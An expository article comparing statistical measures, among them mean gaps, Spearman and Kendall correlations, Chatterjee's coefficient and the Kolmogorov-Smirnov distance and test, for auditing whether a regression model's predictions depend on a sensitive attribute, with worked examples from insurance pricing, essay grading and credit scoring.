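# Measuring whether a regression model's predictions depend on a sensitive attribute: maximal correlation, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Jensen-Shannon and rank correlations compared

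## What it means for a prediction to be independent of a sensitive attribute

A regression model takes facts about a person or a case and returns a number, such as an insurance premium, an essay grade or a probability of default. This number is the prediction (Ŷ), and the quantity it estimates is the target (Y). Auditors who check the model for discrimination want to know whether, and how strongly, Ŷ depends on a sensitive attribute (S), such as sex, age or ethnicity.

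Insurers can be legally required to make this check. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) bars insurers from discriminating unfairly by race, sex, religion, disability and several other attributes. It also directs the state's insurance commissioner to set out how insurers can show that they have tested their algorithms and outside data. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires life, private car and health insurers to keep controls for finding unfair discrimination by race in their predictive models. They must also document the methods and results of their quantitative tests, though the regulation doesn't specify which statistic to use.

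Essay grading is a newer case. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 22 language models grade American school essays from 1 to 6 and compared the grades with those of human raters. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) covers 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, where a model might give writers lower grades because of their first language. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports a similar check for French, which found no bias by language, gender or task in the study's core set of essays.

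Judges in Broward County, Florida, use a score for the risk of reoffending when they set bail, according to the Stanford MS&E 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Lenders use credit scores similarly. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, according to the leasing federation Leaseurope. The rules for such systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

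These tools produce a score rather than a yes-or-no recommendation because, as Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) point out in *Fair Regression*, practitioners often resist software that limits their autonomy by recommending a decision. A score leaves the decision to the judge or lender, but it makes the auditor's job harder because nobody may yet know what cutoff they will use.

### A running example

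An invented population has two groups of equal size, A and B. The target, such as an exam mark, follows a normal distribution in each group, with a mean of 47.5 in group A and 52.5 in group B. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is 10 within each group. About 95% of values in a normal distribution lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so about 95% of group A has marks between 27.5 and 67.5.

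A model's predictions of these marks are also normally distributed within each group, with the same two means but a standard deviation of only 5.

| | Mean, group A | Mean, group B | Standard deviation within a group | Standardized gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target Y | 47.5 | 52.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Prediction Ŷ | 47.5 | 52.5 | 5 | 1 |

The standardized gap d is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within a group. The model reproduces the five-point difference exactly, but d doubles because the predictions vary less around their group means. This reduced spread is common in practice. For the median model that Rangel and Davalos tested, the spread of the model's grades was 0.62 times that of the human grades.

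The density and the cumulative distribution function (CDF) each describe a distribution in full. The density is a smooth version of a histogram, and its height at a value gives the share of the group per point of score near that value. Group A's density peaks at 47.5 with a height of about 0.08, so roughly 8% of the group has a prediction within half a point of 47.5. The CDF, written F(t), gives the share of the group with predictions at or below t, and it rises from 0 to 1 as t grows. Auditors tend to find the CDF easier to work with because they can estimate F(50) by finding the share of people with predictions of 50 or less, whereas estimating a density requires deciding how to smooth a finite set of points into a curve.

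### Demographic parity

The requirement that Ŷ be statistically independent of S goes by the name of demographic parity, or statistical parity. Agarwal and colleagues write it for a numerical prediction as

P(Ŷ ≥ z | S = s) = P(Ŷ ≥ z) for every group s and every value z.

A model's predictions are independent of a sensitive attribute if, for every value t, the share of predictions at or below t is the same in each group as in the whole population. With two groups, A and B, this means that the CDFs of their predictions satisfy F_A(t) = F_B(t) for every t.

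*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) gives the general definition of independence, which requires every event to be equally probable in every group. An event can be any set of predictions, such as "between 40 and 45, or above 70". This is no stricter than requiring equal CDFs, because the CDF fixes the probability of every event. The share of predictions between 40 and 45, for example, is F(45) − F(40). Agarwal and colleagues can therefore check only one-sided intervals without missing any dependence. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same condition as a single equation, which sets the largest vertical gap between the two groups' CDFs, known as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, to zero. With more than two groups, all of them must share one distribution.

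If the score Ŷ satisfies demographic parity, then a rule of the form "accept everyone at or above z" accepts the same share of each group for every z. The converse also holds, since the definition requires equal acceptance rates at every z. An auditor who establishes parity for the score therefore need not know which cut-off will later be used to make decisions. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, the cut-off must be the same for everybody. A decision maker who sets a different one for each group can accept different shares of the groups even when the score satisfies parity.

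The predictions in the running example fail at every cut-off, though not equally badly:

| Cut-off | Group A at or above it | Group B at or above it | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 69.1% | 93.3% | 24.2 |
| 50 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 38.3 |
| 55 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 24.2 |
| 60 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 6.1 |

At a cut-off of 60, the gap in percentage points is the smallest in the table, but members of group B are almost eleven times as likely as members of group A to reach the cut-off. So even when the complete distributions are known, there is more than one reasonable way to measure how far the predictions are from parity.

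### Why equal means are not enough

Some papers use a weaker condition than independence. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) defines demographic parity as equal average premiums in the two groups and incorrectly adds that this implies independence. Independence implies equal means, but predictions with equal means can still depend heavily on the group.

In a variant of the running example, both groups have a mean prediction of 50, but the standard deviation is 5 in group A and 10 in group B. The groups have the same mean, and half of each reaches a cut-off of 50. At a cut-off of 60, however, the share is 2.3% in group A and 15.9% in group B, about seven times as high. If the score were a premium, both the most expensive and the cheapest policies would go overwhelmingly to group B. Agarwal and colleagues note that several earlier methods for fair regression could miss such differences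 because they constrained only a few moments (summary quantities such as means and correlations) and not the full distribution.

Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, argue that full parity is often too strict, because forcing the groups' distributions to coincide everywhere can greatly reduce accuracy, including in ranges of the score where no one has a fairness concern. They point to British and European pay-transparency rules, which require firms to report medians and quartiles, and to American lending audits, which compare approval rates at the cut-offs in use. They propose requiring parity only at a few chosen thresholds or quantiles. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, still compare the whole distribution but let the groups differ by up to a set tolerance.

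The case for relaxing the requirement seems good, at least where the cut-offs are known and stable, but applying a tolerance still requires measuring the distance from parity. In classification, an auditor can do this by counting acceptances. With a continuous prediction, the result can depend heavily on the method. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, trained 22 models on each of three standard tasks: predicting law students' grades, crime in American communities and medical insurance costs. They scored each model's dependence on the sensitive attribute by estimating the ratio of the two groups' densities, and repeated this with different classifiers inside the estimator. For one pair of classifiers, the rank correlations between the resulting scores were 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 on the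 three tasks, so which model looked fairer depended largely on the choice of classifier.

### Separation and sufficiency

Demographic parity does not involve the target Y, but two other common criteria, separation and sufficiency, do. Separation requires Ŷ to be independent of S given Y, so among people with the same true outcome, every group must have the same distribution of predictions. Sufficiency requires Y to be independent of S given Ŷ, so among people with the same prediction, every group must have the same distribution of outcomes. Rank correlations, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, Jensen-Shannon divergence and maximal correlation all concern demographic parity when applied to Ŷ and S. None of them uses Y, so an auditor can compute them before any outcomes are known.

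No prediction can satisfy both demographic parity and sufficiency if the groups differ in Y, as they do in the running example. Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of S, and sufficiency requires Y to be independent of S given Ŷ. Together, these conditions imply that Y is independent of S. The conflict between demographic parity and separation is less general. Barocas and colleagues prove it for a target with two values, provided that the score is related to the target, but note that the proof fails when the target can take more values, as it usually can in regression.

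In the running example, predictions can satisfy sufficiency but fail demographic parity and separation. Suppose each person's mark equals the prediction plus random noise with variance 75, unrelated to the group. The variance of the marks within each group is then 25 + 75 = 100, which matches the figure above. Sufficiency holds exactly, because a prediction of 50 implies the same distribution of marks in group A as in group B. Demographic parity fails at every cut-off. Separation also fails, because among people whose mark is 50, those in group B had predictions 3.75 points higher on average than those in group A.

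### What a violation establishes

Demographic parity is violated when the distribution of predictions differs between groups, but whether the difference is unjust depends on information outside those distributions. Barocas and colleagues contrast a decision maker who treats people worse because of their group with one whose decisions reflect existing inequality in society. Both may produce the same gap in acceptance rates, in which case any measure computed from Ŷ and S alone takes the same value for both.

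A model can violate parity even if S has been removed from its inputs. Many features correlate slightly with sex or ethnicity, and a model that combines enough of them can recover the attribute quite accurately.

Barocas and colleagues examined Federal Reserve credit score data from 2003 on 174,047 people and found that the CDF of the score differed strongly between racial groups. Yet people with similar scores had fairly similar repayment records whatever their group, as sufficiency roughly requires. When they chose a separate cut-off for each group to equalize acceptance rates, the errors became very uneven. Among people who went on to fall seriously behind on their debts, the share accepted was more than three times as high in the Black group as in the Asian group.

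Opinions differ by field on which fairness criterion should apply. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) favours sufficiency for private insurance. Ireland's private health insurers instead charge everyone on a given plan the same premium, so the healthy subsidize the sick. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* cites this system as strict adherence to parity. Satisfying a criterion also does not guarantee fair treatment. A company could hire from both groups at the same rate while choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other, and acceptance rates alone would not reveal it.

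### The size of a dependence and the test for one

Everything so far has concerned whole populations, but an auditor has only a sample. The auditor has to distinguish how large the dependence is from whether there is enough evidence that any exists. Dependence measures are used to estimate the size, and significance tests to assess the evidence. A test does this through the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one in the sample if Ŷ and S were independent.

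An effect size and a p-value can lead to opposite conclusions about whether predictions depend on a sensitive attribute. Suppose the average predictions for two groups differ by half a point, with a standard deviation of 5, so the effect size d is 0.1. With 100 people per group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.71 points and the p-value is about 0.48, so the test doesn't detect a difference. With 10,000 people per group, the standard error falls to 0.07 and the p-value drops below one in a billion. An auditor who reported only p-values would clear the model in the small sample and flag it in the large one, even though the gap is half a point in both.

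The size of a measure can mislead on its own. Two finite samples almost never have identical CDFs, even when they come from the same distribution, so a measure that cannot go below zero is above zero on average when the predictions are perfectly independent of the attribute. This average is the measure's noise floor, and it is higher for smaller groups.

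## A first check with group means and rank correlations

The oldest dependence measures can be positive or negative. When predictions are independent of the attribute, sampling errors in the two directions cancel out, so these measures average about zero across samples and have no noise floor unless the auditor takes their absolute values. They take minutes to compute, but all of them can be zero even when the dependence is strong.

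### The mean gap and Pearson's correlation

The mean gap is the difference between the two groups' average predictions. In the running example the gap is 5 points in favour of group B, and the standardized gap d is 1. In a real sample the two groups' variances differ a little, so the standard deviation used for d is normally the square root of the weighted average of the two variances, with weights based on group size.

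The standardized gap, d, makes models with different scales comparable, but it can make a trivial difference look serious. A d of 0.8 is large by convention, but Peres (2025) points out in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* that if people's blood glucose varies little, it may be a difference of 0.2 mmol/L, which might not be clinically important. The mean gap is in marks or euros, so a reader can judge it directly, and an auditor should report it next to d.

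Pearson's correlation r is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. To apply it to two groups, the auditor codes group A as 0 and group B as 1. Then r² is the share of the predictions' variance that lies between the groups. Each group's mean is 2.5 points from the overall mean of 50, so the variance between groups is 2.5² = 6.25. The variance within groups is 25, so the total is 31.25. The share is 6.25 / 31.25 = 0.2, and r = √0.2 ≈ 0.447.

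If p and q are the two groups' shares of the population, the general formula, which appears in *Nonoverlap proportion and the representation of point-biserial variation*, is

r = d√(pq) / √(1 + d²pq).

So r depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on the gap between their means. If group B made up only 10% of the population, the same d of 1 would give an r of 0.287.

Pearson's correlation measures only how well a straight line describes the relationship. With two groups, this is enough to detect any difference in means, because a straight line can always pass through two means, and r is zero exactly when they are equal. For an attribute such as age, r can miss a curved relationship.

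### Ranks and pairs

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. The auditor replaces each prediction with its position in the sorted list of predictions, and does the same for the attribute. Tied values each get the average of the positions they occupy.

Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs of people in which the person with the higher S also has the higher Ŷ, minus the share in which that person has the lower Ŷ.

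Both coefficients assume that the values of S have an order. Two groups can go in either order, since swapping them only flips the sign. Three or more ethnic groups have no natural order, so an auditor has to compare them two at a time or use a test such as Kruskal-Wallis. That test compares all the groups at once but doesn't show which ones score higher.

With two groups, A and B, both coefficients reduce to a simpler quantity, the Mann-Whitney statistic U. It counts the pairs, made of one member from each group, in which the member of B has the higher prediction. If the predictions are 44, 47 and 50 in group A and 49, 52 and 58 in group B, the member of B has the higher prediction in eight of the nine possible pairs, so U = 8. U can also be calculated from the ranks. Group B holds ranks 3, 5 and 6, which add up to 14. The lowest possible total for three ranks is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and each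 pair in which the member of B has the higher prediction adds one to that total, so U = 14 − 6 = 8.

Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the chance, C, that a random member of B scores above a random member of A, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher. C is also the area under the ROC curve for guessing someone's group from the prediction.

In the running example, the difference between a random member of B and a random member of A follows a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 25 + 25 = 50. Its standard deviation is 7.07, so the probability that it is above zero is Φ(5 / 7.07) = Φ(0.707) ≈ 0.76, where Φ is the CDF of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the general form, C = Φ(d/√2). They checked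 it on 9,298 heart-attack patients in Ontario, comparing the ages of those who died within 30 days with the ages of those who survived. Counting pairs gave 0.759, and the version of the formula that allows for unequal variances gave 0.760. In their simulations, the formula did worst for log-normal data, which have a long right tail. Insurance premiums often have a similar tail, so counting pairs is safer for them.

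To get from C to Spearman's coefficient, divide all the ranks by the number of people, so that they run from 0 to 1. The average rank in group B then exceeds the average in group A by C − 0.5. The ranks are spread evenly, which gives them a standard deviation of 1/√12, and the group code has a standard deviation of √(pq). Combining these gives

Spearman = √(pq) × (C − 0.5) × √12 = √(3pq) × (2C − 1).

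For the running example this is 0.5 × 0.260 × 3.464 ≈ 0.45. Kendall's tau-b coefficient, which corrects for ties, equals √(2pq) × (2C − 1).

| Measure | Example, equal groups | Same d, B only 10% | Upper limit, equal groups | Upper limit, B only 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized gap d | 1 | 1 | none | none |
| Pearson | 0.447 | 0.287 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance C | 0.760 | 0.760 | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman | 0.451 | 0.270 | 0.866 | 0.520 |
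| Kendall's tau-b | 0.368 | 0.221 | 0.707 | 0.424 |
| 2C − 1 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 1 | 1 |

For two groups of known size, Spearman, Kendall and Mann-Whitney give the same measurement on three different scales, so reporting all three in an audit provides no more evidence than reporting one.

### Why Spearman's coefficient stops at 0.87

Spearman's coefficient can be below 1 even when every prediction in group B is higher than every prediction in group A, because the predictions vary within each group and the attribute doesn't. With two people in each group, the predictions have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the attribute has tied ranks within each group: 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5. The correlation between these ranks is 0.894, and it falls towards 0.866 as the groups grow.

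Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) show in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* that ties multiply the variance of the ranks by one minus the probability that three people drawn at random all share a value. With two equal groups, the second and third person each match the first with probability 1/2, so that probability is 1/4. The ceiling on Spearman's coefficient is therefore √0.75 ≈ 0.866. Some texts define the coefficient without the correction for ties, which lowers the ceiling to 0.75 and gives the running example a score of 0.39. Common software applies the correction. For example, the standard correlation function in R, used in the actuarial textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), returns the corrected value.

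The ceiling assumes that the predictions have no ties. If a model gave one grade to everybody in group A and another to everybody in group B, the ranks would match perfectly and the coefficient would be 1. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) warns for this reason that the value can mislead unless the reader knows the attainable range. An auditor who reads 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 will underrate the dependence, which is 52% of the ceiling.

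2C − 1, also known as the rank-biserial correlation or Cliff's delta, avoids the problem. When the predictions have no ties, it equals Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which is Kendall's coefficient computed only on pairs without ties. Pohle and colleagues prefer gamma to tau-b because gamma can always reach 1.

### What these coefficients do well

The sign of the difference in means or of the rank correlation shows which group gets the higher predictions. Higher predictions can benefit a group, as with grades, or harm it, as with insurance premiums. The two signs can also disagree. If three members of group A have premiums of 400, 410 and 900 euros and three members of group B have premiums of 420, 430 and 440, group A pays more on average (570 against 430). Yet the member of B pays more in six of the nine pairs, so the rank correlation has the opposite sign. An auditor who finds such a conflict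 should look at the individual predictions.

Rank correlations are robust to outliers. In the sample of six above, the mean gap is 6 and Pearson's correlation is 0.69. If someone mistypes the 58 as 580, the mean gap jumps to 180, but Pearson's correlation drops to 0.45 because the error inflates the variance more than the gap. The ranks don't change, so Spearman's coefficient stays at 0.68. The drawback is that it would also stay at 0.68 if the 580 were a real premium.

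For the same reason, no transformation that preserves order changes a rank correlation. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) lists this among the features the two measures share. A model of a premium and a model of its logarithm get the same Spearman coefficient, but generally different Pearson correlations.

When Ŷ and S are independent, the tie-corrected Spearman coefficient has a standard deviation of about 1/√n in a sample of n people, whatever the distributions of Ŷ and S. With 100 people in each of the two groups, that is 0.071, so the example's coefficient of 0.45 is more than six standard deviations from zero. Pohle and colleagues provide confidence intervals, which had been missing for most rank correlations.

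Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations work directly with a numerical attribute, so an auditor checking for dependence on age doesn't have to choose a cutoff between "young" and "old".

### Dependence that cancels out

Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, object that these coefficients capture only a limited class of patterns, such as straight lines and relationships that always rise. In their example, a variable spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a Pearson correlation of zero with its square. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022), in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, repeat the objection for insurance pricing, where it clearly applies because both the youngest and the oldest drivers may be expensive to insure.

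Suppose a car insurer's customers are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80, and its model sets the premium in euros at

Ŷ = 400 + (age − 50)² / 2.

The premium is 850 euros at age 20, falls to 400 at age 50 and rises back to 850 at age 80. Age determines the premium completely, yet the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients are all zero. Spearman's coefficient is −1 among drivers under 50 and +1 among drivers over 50, and the two halves cancel over the whole range.

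The cancellation depends on the customers' ages. If the insurer used the same formula but had no customers over 70, Pearson's correlation would be −0.61 and Spearman's −0.49. An auditor would correctly report that the premium depends on age, but might conclude that it always falls with age, even though it rises after 50.

Average premiums by ten-year age band would show the pattern, at 717, 517, 417, 417, 517 and 717 euros. Average age by premium would not, because the mean age at every premium is 50. A driver who pays 600 euros, for example, is either 30 or 70. Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization*, raise this problem with a common way of training fair models, in which a second network learns to predict S from Ŷ and the first learns to make those predictions inaccurate. Such training can end once the average of S is the same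 at every value of Ŷ, which doesn't guarantee demographic parity when S is continuous.

The coefficients can also miss a dependence when there are two groups. In the earlier variant of the running example, both groups have a mean of 50 but group B's predictions are twice as spread out. The mean gap, d and Pearson's correlation are zero because the means are equal. The rank correlations are zero too, because the difference between the predictions for a random member of B and a random member of A is symmetric around zero, which makes C exactly 0.5. Group B has most of the highest and lowest ranks, but its average rank is the same as group A's. More data wouldn't help, since C is 0.5 in the whole population.

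An auditor who suspected this could replace each prediction with its distance from 50 and repeat the checks. The distance is larger for a random member of B than for a random member of A with probability 0.70, and Spearman's coefficient on the distances is 0.35. But the auditor has to guess the right transformation. Maximal correlation searches for it automatically, and one version uses Spearman's coefficient in place of Pearson's.

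### Chatterjee's coefficient

Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, offers a way to keep the simplicity of ranks without assuming that the relationship only rises or only falls. To apply it to age, sort the n people by age and write down the rank r of each person's prediction among all the predictions. Then add up the jumps in rank between neighbours in the list:

ξ = 1 − 3 × (|r₂ − r₁| + |r₃ − r₂| + … + |rₙ − rₙ₋₁|) / (n² − 1).

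If the prediction is independent of age, neighbours' ranks differ by (n + 1)/3 on average. The n − 1 differences then have an expected total of (n² − 1)/3, so ξ averages zero. If the prediction is a smooth function of age, people of nearly the same age have nearly the same rank, so the differences are small whether the prediction is rising or falling with age at that point.

For 100 drivers with evenly spaced ages and the U-shaped premium, the premium ranks fall by about two at each step until age 50 and then rise by about two. If no two premiums are equal, the sizes of these steps add up to 197 and ξ is 0.94. ξ approaches 1 as the sample grows. Chatterjee proves that the limiting value is 0 only if the variables are independent, and 1 only if the second variable is a function of the first. In small samples, ξ is below 1 even for a perfect relationship. With 20 people and no ties, its highest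 possible value is 0.86.

The coefficient is deliberately asymmetric. For the U-shaped premium, its limiting value is 1 from age to premium, because age determines the premium, but 0.25 from premium to age, because each premium corresponds to two possible ages. Chatterjee found a more extreme case in Francis Galton's 1875 data on the sizes of peas in 700 pairs of mother and daughter plants. The coefficient was 0.11 from mother to daughter and 0.92 from daughter to mother, because each recorded daughter size occurred with only one mother size. He attributes this to some quirk in how the data were collected.

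The direction matters for two groups as well. Sorting people by group leaves everyone in a group tied, and the method then breaks the ties at random, so the result changes from run to run. It is better to sort by prediction. With two groups of equal size, Chatterjee's formula for tied data then simplifies to

ξ = 1 − 2K / n,

where K is the number of neighbours in the sorted list who belong to different groups. If Ŷ and S are independent, about half of all neighbours do, and ξ is about zero. In the running example the share is about 40%, which gives a ξ of 0.20. In the variant with equal means and unequal spreads it is 42%, for a ξ of 0.16, where Spearman's coefficient is zero. Sorting by group instead would give limiting values of only 0.12 and 0.02.

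This generality reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a dependence that exists. With 100 people in each group, both ξ and Spearman's coefficient have a standard deviation of about 0.071 under independence. In the running example, Spearman's coefficient is 6.4 standard deviations from zero, but ξ is only 2.9 standard deviations from zero.

The difference is far greater for small gaps, because halving d roughly halves Spearman's coefficient but quarters ξ. At d = 0.1, Spearman's coefficient is about 0.049 and ξ is about 0.0025. The sample needed to put the population value two standard deviations from zero is about 1,700 people for Spearman's coefficient and about 640,000 for ξ. *Exact Detection Thresholds and Minimax Optimality of Chatterjee's Correlation Coefficient* (2021) works out the general rule. According to the summary in *A survey of some recent developments in measures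 of association* (Chatterjee, 2022), the smallest departure from independence that ξ can detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for standard tests. Detecting a gap half as large therefore takes 16 times as many people with ξ, compared with four times as many with standard tests. *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2021) proposes a revised coefficient that recovers much of the lost power by comparing each person with several neighbours rather than one.

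Chatterjee applied ξ and four other general tests of dependence to the activity of 4,381 yeast genes over time. ξ picked out 215 genes that the other tests all missed, and most of these had activity that clearly rose and fell in cycles. The genes that ξ missed and other tests found tended to have slight upward or downward trends, or changes in spread. Auditors are often looking for a slight trend with age or a slight gap between the sexes. ξ also doesn't show whether a relationship is increasing or decreasing, so it works better as a supplement to Spearman's coefficient than as a replacement. If ξ is clearly above zero while Spearman's coefficient is near zero, that is a reason to plot the predictions against the attribute.

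## Comparing group distributions with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between two groups' CDFs:

KS = max over t of |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|.

The KS distance is zero only if both groups' predictions have the same distribution, which is what demographic parity requires. A rank correlation can be zero even when the distributions differ, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. The KS distance is 1 if every prediction in one group is higher than every prediction in the other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists it among the statistics that earlier work used to measure demographic parity, along with the Mann-Whitney statistic and the Wasserstein distance.

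### Computing the distance

In a sample, each CDF is a step function. If group A has n people, its CDF rises by 1/n at each of their predictions and is flat in between. Group B's CDF rises in steps of 1/m. To find the distance:

1. Sort the predictions of both groups into a single list.
2. Go through the list from the lowest value, raising a group's CDF by one step for each of its members.
3. After each distinct value, record the absolute difference between the two CDFs.
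4. Take the largest difference.

For the sample of six people used earlier, the steps give:

| Prediction | 44 | 47 | 49 | 50 | 52 | 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | A | B | A | B | B |
| F_A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F_B | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Gap | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The distance is 2/3, and it occurs at both 47 and 50.

If several people have the same prediction, the program must count all of them before it records a gap. For example, if everyone in both groups has a prediction of 50, a program that records the gap after counting only group A will report a distance of 1 instead of the correct value, 0.

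### The worst possible cut-off

If a rule accepts everyone whose prediction is above t, a group's selection rate is 1 − F(t), where F is the CDF of its predictions. The gap between two groups' selection rates therefore equals the gap between their CDFs at t, and the KS distance is the largest such gap that any single cut-off could produce. If the KS distance is 0.10 in the population, no common cut-off can select the two groups at rates more than 10 percentage points apart.

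In the running example, the worst cut-off is 50. As t increases, the gap F_A(t) − F_B(t) grows for as long as group A's density is higher than group B's, and shrinks after that. Two normal densities with the same standard deviation cross halfway between their means. That point is d/2 standard deviations above group A's mean and d/2 below group B's, so

KS = Φ(d/2) − Φ(−d/2) = 2Φ(d/2) − 1.

With d = 1, this is 2Φ(0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.383, which is the difference between the 69.1% of group B and the 30.9% of group A who score above 50. For small d, it is about 0.4 × d.

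The distance also measures how well a single cut-off can identify someone's group. With groups of equal size, guessing "B" above the cut-off where the distributions differ most and "A" below it is right (1 + KS)/2 of the time, or 69% in the example.

In the variant with equal means and unequal spreads, where the rank correlations are zero, the KS distance is 0.161. The gap reaches this size at two cut-offs, 43.2 and 56.8, because group B has more people than group A both below 43.2 and above 56.8.

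The KS distance measures differences in percentage points, but some legal standards use ratios. Agarwal and colleagues cite the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In the running example, group A's rate is 74% of group B's at a cut-off of 45, 45% at 50 and 9% at 60. Above 50, the ratio keeps falling even though the gap in percentage points shrinks. A low KS distance doesn't guarantee compliance with the rule. If the group means differed by only half a point, the distance would be 0.04, but at a cut-off of 60 the selection rates would be 2.0% and 2.6%, a ratio of 79%.

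### Group against group or group against everyone

Feng and colleagues compare one group's CDF with the other's, as above. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group's CDF with that of the whole population, and let the user set a separate tolerance for each group. The second convention gives smaller numbers, because the population includes the group itself. If the groups' shares of the population are p and q, the overall CDF is F = pF_A + qF_B, and therefore

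F_A − F = q(F_A − F_B) and F_B − F = p(F_B − F_A).

In the running example, each group is 0.191 from the population, which is half the distance of 0.383 between the groups. If group B made up 10% of the population, group A would be 0.038 from the population and group B 0.345. With a tolerance of 0.05, group A would then pass and group B would fail, although both distances come from the same disparity. A tolerance is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also states whether it applies to the distance between groups or the distance from each group to the population.

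With three or more groups, Charpentier and colleagues and *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) use the largest distance between any two groups. This is always between one and two times the largest distance between a group and the population.

### The test

The KS distance is an effect size. The KS test is a way to decide whether a sample distance is too large to put down to chance. At the 5% level, it rejects the hypothesis that both groups have the same distribution if the distance is above approximately

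1.358 × √((n + m) / (nm)).

The number 1.358 is √(ln(2/0.05)/2), and an auditor who wants a different significance level can replace the 0.05.

If there are no ties, the same critical value works for exam marks, premiums or any other prediction. The distance depends only on the order of the two groups' members in the sorted list, and if the predictions are independent of the group, every order is equally likely. With three people in each group there are 20 possible orders, and 12 of them give a distance of 2/3 or more, so the p-value for the sample of six is 0.6. The two orders that separate the groups completely give a p-value of 0.1, so a model tested on three people per group can never fail at the 5% level.

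The critical value falls quickly as the sample grows. The last column of the table gives the gap between group means that would produce a population distance equal to the critical value, if the standard deviation is 5 as in the running example.

| People per group | Approximate 5% critical value | Corresponding gap in means, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.384 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.192 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.8 |
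| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.24 |

A model with a half-point gap has a population Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.04. It passes the test about 90% of the time with 100 people per group and almost always fails with 10,000. With 25 people per group, even the running example's five-point gap is borderline.

The smaller group limits what the test can detect. With 1,000 people in group A and 50 in group B, the critical value is 0.197, about the same as with 100 in each. Adding more people to group A cannot bring it below 0.192. Comparing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. Four ethnic groups form six pairs, and an auditor who divides the 5% significance level equally among them has to raise the critical value's multiplier from 1.358 to about 1.66.

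Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, object that earlier work on fair regression used the KS distance without a significance test. They instead compare the groups' prediction errors and count a system as fair if a test finds no significant difference. This seems worse than no test, because a company could pass by supplying a sample too small to reveal a difference.

Reporting the distance with a margin of error is more informative. Charpentier and colleagues use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample CDF for a group of n people differs from the population CDF by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) at every point. With 100 people and δ = 0.025, this limit is 0.148. Adding the limits for two groups of that size gives a margin of 0.296 with at least 95% confidence, so a measured distance of 0.383 is consistent with a population distance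 anywhere from 0.09 to 0.68. With 10,000 people per group, the range is 0.35 to 0.41. These ranges are wider than necessary because the two groups' errors rarely both reach their limits and add up.

### What the distance leaves out

The KS distance is not very sensitive to differences in the tails. Near the ends of the scale, both CDFs are close to 0 or close to 1, so the gap between them is small even if the groups' chances of selection are very different. At a cut-off of 60 in the running example, members of group B are eleven times as likely to qualify as members of group A, but the gap is only 0.061. With 200 people per group, the critical value is 0.136, so a gap of this size would not lead to rejection. But about one member of group A and 13 of group B would qualify, and comparing those counts directly would give a p-value of about 0.002. If the auditor knows the cut-off in advance,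 it is better to compare the selection rates there.

Le Nhat and colleagues define a version of the distance that includes only gaps at scores at or above a chosen threshold. They give the example of a hospital that closely monitors patients with high predicted risk, where differences among low-risk patients may not matter. In the running example, a threshold of 60 excludes the large gap at 50 and gives a distance of 0.061. The auditor still has to judge whether 6 percentage points is a lot when hardly anyone qualifies.

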